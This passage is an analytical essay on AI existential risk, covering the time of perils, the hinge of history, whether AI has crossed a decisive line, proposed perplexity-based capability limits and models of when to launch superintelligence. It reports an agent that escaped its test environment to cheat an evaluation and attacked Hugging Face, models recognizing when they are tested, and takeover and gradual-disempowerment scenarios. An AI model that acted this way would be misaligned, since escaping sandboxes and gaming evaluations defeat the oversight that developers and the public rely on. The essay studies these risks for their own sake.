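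The assumption that nothing valuable follows human extinction is also doubtful. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization. If none did, he thinks aliens would have about an even chance of eventually settling this part of space. If those civilizations were as good as a human one, the loss from extinction would be about a quarter as large, and the 200 centuries would shrink to about 50. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilization too, so the value of stopping it depends on whether its civilization would be worse than a human one.

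### Wisdom and wealth

People who expect the risk to fall usually argue that humanity will learn to handle its power. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much.

Thorstad uses unity as a test case. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people started to care about everyone, it would be protecting twenty times as many people as before, so he argues that preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. For India and China, which each have more than 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. His inference from motivation to results is weak, because a small increase in motivation can be enough to get a treaty signed, and a treaty can remove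 most of a danger. But even a twentyfold fall in risk, from 20 percent to 1 percent, would make the policy in the table worth only 2 centuries.

Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economist, argued more precisely that as people get richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose in a disaster, so a rational society spends a growing share of its income on safety. He proved that, under certain conditions, existential risk rises for a time and then falls toward zero if society spends optimally.

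Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it fits the main dangers. In the model, risk grows with consumption, as it does with climate change. The risks from AI and engineered diseases grow with technology, and research on safety can add to them. Ord himself opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people could also use them to steer an asteroid toward Earth. Countries are also unlikely to spend the ideal amount on safety, since each would rather let others pay for protection that everyone shares.

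### Settling other planets

Sagan thought that civilizations must travel into space to survive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting a colony on Mars. A second planet would help humanity survive asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these natural dangers make up a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. MacAskill puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact at about one in 100 million and notes that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 kilometers.

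Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine powerful enough to control all life on Earth. He is just as skeptical that a colony would protect against engineered diseases, though it might help more than he allows. The trip to Mars takes months, which is long enough to detect a virus that kills quickly before an infected ship arrives, but not one that spreads silently for a year.

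Colonies around other stars would be harder to destroy, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away, far too late to keep the time of perils short. Forethought's essay gives a reason to expect them sooner. Sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output, and an intelligence explosion could make this possible surprisingly early.

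Distant colonies would still have little warning of a fast attacker. News of a disaster travels at the speed of light, so a hostile probe moving at 99 percent of that speed would reach a colony four light-years away only about two weeks after the news. Early colonies would also depend on the AI that made them possible, so people would have to survive that AI's arrival before the colonies could protect anyone.

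### Aligned AI as a protector

Most of the case for a sharp drop in risk therefore depends on AI. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since AI makes up most of the risk in Ord's estimate, and it limits what Thorstad can conclude. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) called the hypothesis probably false, but the later version finds only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

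Rendall argues that inconclusive is good enough. A single benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all rivals might suppress every other existential risk. He gives a probability of 5 or 10 percent to the idea that this or something else will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent after this century and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent. The policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

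0.02 × (0.1 × 10,000v + 0.9 × 5v) ≈ 20v

That is 200 times its value if the drop is impossible. At a probability of 1 percent, it would still be worth about 2 centuries. Rendall admits that his figure is a subjective judgment, but his reply holds for a wide range of figures. To restore Thorstad's original result, someone would have to be almost certain that no lasting drop will come.

On the same numbers, making the later drop in risk more likely is even more important, because surviving this century does much less good if the danger continues afterward. Raising the probability of the drop from 10 to 11 percent would add about 80 centuries, four times as much as the cut in this century's risk.

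Alignment might not be enough to produce the drop in risk. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever has it, including the power to make terrible weapons more easily. An AI that obeys its owner does not protect against an owner who wants to start a pandemic. Nielsen adds that much alignment work speeds up progress toward these dangerous abilities.

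A protector would have to stop people everywhere from misusing their own AI systems, and doing so permanently would require power that nobody could take away. If its goals or its owner's goals were bad, they would be locked in, which counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. Countries could instead share the job by inspecting one another's AI systems, which would make abuse harder, but the agreement might break down. Reducing existential risk to 0.01 percent per century requires protection that is both nearly unbreakable and safe to leave in place, and nobody has shown how to build that.

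### Whether this is the most influential time

A period can be dangerous without being the best time to act. MacAskill therefore distinguishes how influential a time is from how important its events are. He measures influence by the expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly instead of investing it. A prehistoric hunter who could have changed all later history, but had no way of knowing how, would have lived at a pivotal time and still had little influence in this sense.

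MacAskill chose this measure because it bears on whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares about the distant future should probably save it for later generations to spend, unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

In an early version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) wrote that many people he knew who cared about the long-term future gave this century more than a 30 percent chance of being the most influential ever. He thought this was far too high. He argued that, before looking at any evidence, a person should reason like someone drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion of them, and the chance of being among the million most influential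 would be one in a million trillion.

Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely unlikely, yet people who see it believe what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, a sensible person suspects that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks people who conclude that they live at the most influential time should similarly suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, raising the starting probability to 10 percent would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a typical successful medical trial, that ratio is about three.

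He concedes the present is unusual in relevant ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew at 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10 billion billion times today's world output. But people living two centuries from now might also be on one planet in a fast-growing economy, so these facts are better evidence for an influential period of a few thousand years than for an influential present.

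MacAskill also argues that later generations will probably be able to use money better than people today, because knowledge has kept improving. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing about most threats to human survival, so that person would have done more good by passing money on to people today.

### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live in the future. If people knew that it was true, they would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that survival is especially uncertain now.

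Mogensen therefore assumes only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of extinction soon. This changes the starting probability. Let N be the number of people living now or later, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the starting probability is at least

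0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. It is still small, mainly because the question concerns a million individuals. For whole generations, the same 10 percent chance that this generation is the last gives it at least a 10 percent chance of being the most influential of those that remain, because a last generation would be the only one remaining.

Mogensen also finds a gap in MacAskill's argument from the historical trend. MacAskill counts efforts to increase the number of altruists as investment but seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending, and he gives no clear rule for telling them apart. He needs to compare spending with investing at the same moment. If the good that people can do through each has risen equally since 1600, the trend gives them no reason to save.

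These objections remove much of the case against the claim that people are living at the hinge of history, but they don't show that the claim is true. The estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a generation still needs evidence, and even if the danger is real, people may not know how to reduce it.

### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill has since moved a long way toward the view he criticized. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, describes him as claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. In the passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill makes the more cautious claim that people today can be "pivotal".

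In a 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had been informally comparing the track records of two ways of forecasting. One extends broad historical patterns and assumes that the present is probably ordinary. The other works from the details of how something operates, as when people in early 2020 saw coronavirus cases growing exponentially and expected the world to change. He thought the second had done better on the pandemic, solar power and AI, but said that many leading forecasters did not share his views.

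He also argued, without relying on anyone's record, that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress because investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This is good evidence that the period is special, but weaker evidence that money does more good now than later, which was the question in 2020.

His practical advice has changed more clearly than his answer to that question. In 2020 he concluded that altruists should generally invest for the future. In 2025, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse urged people to start preparing for advanced AI immediately.

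His boldest estimate, in Forethought's essay, is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance here measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. If he is right, at most two later centuries could each reduce it by as much. That would make this one of the most important centuries there will ever be, but perhaps not the most influential in his sense, because later people may know much better what to do with the remaining two-thirds.

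## Where the line lies and whether it has been crossed

If AI is a danger that people have to get past only once, there must be a point at which they have either passed it or failed. In July 2026 Sam Altman said that the singularity had arrived. Four months later he proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would be pointless if it were already too late to choose. His statement and his proposal are consistent only if they concern different lines.

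### Five possible lines

People who talk about a threshold may mean any of at least five events.

| Possible line | How people could tell | When they could tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches people at most tasks | Give both the same wide range of tasks | Soon after testing, though the date depends on the tasks |
| AI automates AI research | Take people off the work and see whether it slows down | Quickly inside the company, later outside it |
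| AI improves itself without people | Leave it alone and see whether each generation builds a better one | After several generations |
| People can no longer stop AI | Try to stop it | When an attempt fails |
| Society changes as much as in the industrial revolution | Compare work, incomes and government before and after | Decades later |

AI's abilities are so uneven that it could come to match people at most tasks without anyone noticing when. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and AI masters one more each month. Someone who takes "most" to mean 90 will put the date more than three years later than someone who takes it to mean 51, and neither month will look special. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation, was passed with similarly little notice. OpenAI, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), recalled that people had talked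 about this milestone for decades, yet ordinary life hardly changed when AI reached it.

Automating the last few percent of AI research speeds it up the most. If AI does a share s of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast, unless computing power runs short first. A company that has automated nearly all of its research may therefore progress much more slowly than one that has automated all of it.

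Self-improvement without people has the sharpest line of the five. Suppose each gain in ability lets an AI system find another gain k times as large. The gains fade away if k is below 1, as in Chalmers's example of gains that keep halving, but never run out if k is 1 or more. Even so, it is hard to tell which side of the line a system is on when k is close to 1. After five rounds, the latest gain is 77 percent of the first if k is 0.95 and 128 percent if k is 1.05, and measurement errors could easily hide the difference.

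People can learn whether they can still stop AI only by trying. Even if a shutdown works, it shows only that they could stop that one system on that day, and a failed attempt may come too late to be a useful warning.

Social change takes longest to recognize. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines were first used in industry, and he did not describe an industrial revolution. The phrase became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884. Because new technology spreads slowly through an economy, AI could cross all the other lines years before the social one.

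### Altman's event horizon

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He later calls technological progress "one smooth curve" and expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit", as each new wonder becomes routine.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing, not even light, can return. The black hole at the center of the Milky Way is so large that a person falling into it would feel almost nothing at the horizon, where the force stretching the body would be about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. No instrument the person carried could detect the crossing either, because the horizon's position depends on where light will be able to go in the future. Both of Altman's statements can be true, because passing a point of no return doesn't have to feel abrupt.

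His curve doesn't support his claim of a horizon. As he notes, exponential growth looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on the curve. If technology improves tenfold each decade, then in any year it is ten times better than a decade earlier and ten times worse than it will be a decade later, so no year stands out. A point of no return would have to come from something else, such as how much people depend on AI or whether rival companies can still agree to stop.

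The metaphor also implies that the outcome is fixed, which Altman does not seem to intend. A person who has crossed the horizon of that black hole will reach its center within about a minute, whatever they do. But Altman gives advice about what to do next. He wants researchers to solve alignment first, and companies then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within limits that society decides. He also does not use "event horizon" as Vinge did, to mean a limit on prediction, since he forecasts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

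He may mean only that nobody can now prevent superintelligence, although people can still influence what it does. But OpenAI has since acted as if stopping were possible. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It also reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That commitment would make no sense if we had already passed an event horizon beyond which superintelligence could not be prevented.

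Amodei's position is easier to reconcile with such choices. He writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the decisions of the people who build and govern it. Mowshowitz quotes and criticizes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman told the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote much the same in response to a post about recent AI advances, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Musk had been saying so since January. Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, made the weaker claim that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which leaves open the possibility of turning back.

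Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote on November 30 that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

Axios defines the singularity as when machines begin to speed up their own development. By that definition, there is good evidence that Altman and Musk are right. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examine internal data and interview its staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI's abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase.

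Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), which reports that Claude takes part in more than 90 percent of the work in some way. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and gave no other help, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the doubling has to come from Claude's help with work that people lead, and from causes other than AI.

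These figures don't show AI improving itself without people. Axios reports that humans still choose research goals, check results and run the computing infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models.

Forecasts differ on how long this will last. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research alongside people by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI that repeatedly improves itself within a few years, according to the LessWrong post *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*.

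AI's results in mathematics and theoretical computer science are evidence about a different line. In summer 2026 OpenAI told officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in these fields. AI now does better than almost everyone at some of the most demanding intellectual work. This doesn't show that it matches people at most tasks, because mathematicians can state a problem exactly and check the answer, whereas a manager or a nurse often has to work out what the problem is.

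Having people in the loop can also mean very little. Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Of more than a billion decisions, its monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing every decision for ten seconds would take one person over 300 years without sleep. People at Anthropic supervise the monitoring systems and see only a tiny fraction of what the agents do.

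The clearest test so far of whether people can stop AI came in July 2026. To cheat on an evaluation, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and could not sustain itself. OpenAI shut it down, which is reassuring about this agent but doesn't show whether every company and government could agree to stop building stronger ones.

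Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only with data on models that Anthropic had not released. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

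Even the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research that Anthropic had set in advance in its safety policy was hard to apply. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood. The company also withheld many of METR's findings, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster, so outsiders can't easily judge for themselves.

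### Losing control without crossing a line

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Even people without a vote have some influence, because they can refuse to cooperate.

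AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes that need. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that employ hardly anyone can use their wealth to influence laws, and media made by AI can shape what voters want. Kulveit and his colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments often neglect citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

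Suppose human influence over important decisions falls by 5 percent a year. It halves in about 14 years and drops to a tenth in 45, but no single year is worse than the others. Turning back also becomes harder over that period. If AI produces a tenth of what people consume, they can switch it off and live a little less well. If it produces 95 percent, and few people remember how to do the work, switching it off could cause a famine. People might reach a point where nobody would dare to stop AI, even if they always have the physical means to do so.

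Retired people are a partial counterexample, since many have considerable wealth and political influence even though the economy doesn't need their labor. But workers have a reason to look after them, because they expect to retire too, and that reason would be missing in an economy run by AI.

A stronger objection is that people would own the AI, and that AI with the right goals could warn them of what was happening. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that property rights depend on courts and governments, which are subject to the same process, and that a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. The outcome then depends on whether people protect their position while they still have the power to do so. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* (December 2026) that many opponents of handing the future to AI had come to see that very strong forces would push toward it.

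### Vague boundaries

Philosophers call terms like "night" vague, because midnight is clearly night and noon is clearly day, but no exact second separates them. The standard example is a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but someone who keeps going ends up with a single grain, which is not a heap. This doesn't show that there are no heaps. Similarly, even if nobody could name the day on which people lost control of AI, that wouldn't show that they can't lose it.

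The automation of AI research also has clear cases at both ends. In 2015, people did practically all of the research. If a future system trained ten generations of successors without any help from researchers, the automation would be complete. Anthropic in late 2026, with AI leading about a quarter of the work, falls between these cases.

Philosophers disagree about borderline cases. Timothy Williamson holds that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Kit Fine holds that a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise. On Fine's view, it can be true that AI crossed a line between 2015 and 2050 even if no statement naming the exact year is true. On either view, better measurements won't always be enough to date the crossing.

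People disagree about whether the singularity has arrived partly because the term is vague and partly because they use it for different things. Altman means a period of rapid change that has begun, while Jackson means AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. They could agree on every detail of the Hugging Face attack and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived, but they could settle that dispute by using a different word for each meaning.

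The paradox of the heap helps explain how people might drift into a situation they would never have chosen. Each decision they hand to AI makes almost no difference, so nobody has a strong reason to object to it. Societies often deal with such problems by setting an exact line where no natural one exists. A voting age of 18, for example, is useful because everyone can tell who has reached it, even though nobody suddenly becomes mature on that birthday.

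### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such lines on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a system with the right goals could escape human control. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, it would mostly have to show that people can monitor what the system is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

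Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested on November 22. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

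log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) ÷ N

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. AI researchers also call this measure pretraining loss.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models typically assign to the correct token rose from 37 percent to more than 45 percent. Kommersant's *Главный научный сотрудник OpenAI предложил ввести единые стандарты безопасности* reports that new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the score was below 0.8, and that Pachocki expects the next big changes between 0.68 and 0.7. At those scores, the probability would be about 50 percent.

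They could come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. This is a sharp bend in what Altman had called a smooth curve, though only on one measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend results from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test used only a small amount of text.

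Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest score possible, and as models approach it, small improvements may bring larger jumps in ability. The score also misses the large gains models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

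Perplexity has another problem as a limit on AI relative to people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, which could match them at very little else. AI passed humans on this measure years ago, so OpenAI would need some other test to decide how far beyond human ability a given score allows AI to go.

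### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published the equivalent curve for Claude. But he argued that perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and get rewards for success.

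Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical perplexity but score 130, 133 and 140.

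Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat. ifeng's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a developer could change its training to worsen the perplexity score without making the model less capable. Even honest companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

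ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports test results that give his worry some support. Anthropic's models scored lower on an automated measure of bad behavior as their pretraining grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models are better behaved, a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

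His figures are a strong argument against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of the work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

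Perplexity does have one advantage over tests of finished models. Developers can forecast it fairly well before training, so they could stop short of a limit, whereas a test of the finished model can only show that they have already crossed it. It would make sense to use perplexity as an early warning and the other tests to decide what a company may do with a finished model.

A company can also stop before it crosses a line defined by computing power, but such lines go out of date. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that.

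Outsiders would still need a way to check that a company had stopped. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies, where they could test models that the public can't use.

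## How each framing changes what to do

Auditors can check whether a company has kept to a limit, but its directors still have to decide whether to start a project that the limit allows. Suppose three directors are considering one that they expect to automate AI research within two years. They have the same forecasts, but each uses a different framing.

The director who sees AI as an endpoint asks which of the company's actions could never be undone. Nobody can recall a system that has escaped human control, so she would accept a long delay to avoid even a small chance of that. She may give too little thought to anything short of the final outcome, such as who loses a job next year. She could also become reckless if she decides that somebody will soon end history whatever the company does, because she would then have a reason to want her company to do it first.

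The director who sees transformative AI as a transition asks what has to come first and how fast the rest can safely follow. He might delay the project until hospitals can detect viruses designed with AI, or until outside auditors can keep up with the research. Because he expects another stage to follow each one, he may overlook a mistake that can't be corrected later. He also tends to ask when to start the project rather than whether to start it.

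The director who sees a threshold wants the company to be ready on the day AI can do research without people. She asks for tested ways to shut systems down, protection against theft, and a decision about who will be in charge. This goal gives the staff something definite to prepare for. But she may ignore harm that builds up gradually before or after the threshold, and the company may cross it before anyone notices.

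### A rule for when to wait

All three directors could use the same simple rule for timing. Let p be the chance that the project goes well if the company launches it now. Waiting a year raises that chance by d, but there is a chance m that whoever was supposed to benefit will be gone by then. Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting is better if

(1 − m)(p + d) > p

which is the same as

d > pm ÷ (1 − m)

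Suppose launching now has an 80 percent chance of success. For a person with a 1 percent annual risk of death, waiting is worthwhile only if a year of safety work adds more than about 0.8 percentage points to that chance. For a civilization with a 0.01 percent annual risk of destruction from other causes, the threshold is about 0.008 points. If a year of work would add half a point, the person should want to launch now, and someone who cares mainly about civilization should want to wait, even though they agree on all the facts.

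The gap becomes very large over several years. Suppose the project starts with a 20 percent chance of disaster, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Who is supposed to benefit | Annual risk while waiting | Best time to launch | Risk of disaster at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person of about 80 | 5% | Now | 20% |
| A person of about 60 | 1% | After 8 years | 8.6% |
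| Civilization | 0.01% | After 51 years | 0.09% |

The rule treats a failed launch as no worse than dying while waiting. That is roughly true for a person who cares only about their own survival, but a failed launch also kills everyone else.

Binder (2021) reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. In the example above, if a discovery cut the risk from 20 to 9 percent overnight, the 60-year-old would launch immediately, at about the same risk as if the discovery had never been made.

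### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

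(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. But people could also launch later, so Bostrom's next model looks for the best delay. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m0 before the launch (2.5 percent, which gives an average of 40 years) and m1 after a successful one (0.07 percent). The best delay in years is

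t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
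| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If safety work is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept, and if it is very slow, waiting usually leads to more deaths than it prevents.

Bostrom then allows the speed of safety work to vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable of AGI, when they can test that system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly toward AGI and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Developers should also base the length of the pause on test results instead of fixing a date. People who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

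Many of these delays are too short because the model assumes a constant death rate. At 2.5 percent a year, more than 200 million people would die next year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than in the model. With a rate of 0.75 percent, the 8 months in the table become about 11 years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years.

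In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong thought the paper assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, and expected people to quote it as a general case for speed. Someone replied that the paper examines one moral view, which could be part of a more complicated one, and does not claim that this view is correct.

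That is a good defense of doing the calculation but not of acting on its result. The model gives no weight to anyone born later, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future people count and waiting reduces existential risk. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but if a company launched superintelligence, it would affect 8 billion people, most of whom the company had never asked. People harmed by waiting would not have consented either, though a government could at least put the choice to its voters.

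### How belief in a decisive line feeds a race

A company that waits may find that a rival has launched first. How much this matters depends on what the company thinks would happen next. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), divide expert opinion into three doctrines:

- Dominance: whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. AI that does AI research increases the leader's advantage, and the leader uses it to develop weapons that could disarm its rivals cheaply.
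- Extinction: superintelligence will be just as powerful, but nobody will control it, so humanity will die out or permanently lose its power.
- Replacement: machines will take over some or most human work, but AI will neither let one country conquer the rest nor destroy civilization.

The dominance doctrine is a threshold framing in which one side wins. The extinction doctrine is an endpoint framing, and the replacement doctrine is closest to the transition framing.

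The timing rule shows why the dominance doctrine encourages racing. Let c be the chance that a rival launches during the year, and q the chance that the rival's launch goes well. Ignoring deaths from other causes, waiting pays if

d > c(p − q) ÷ (1 − c)

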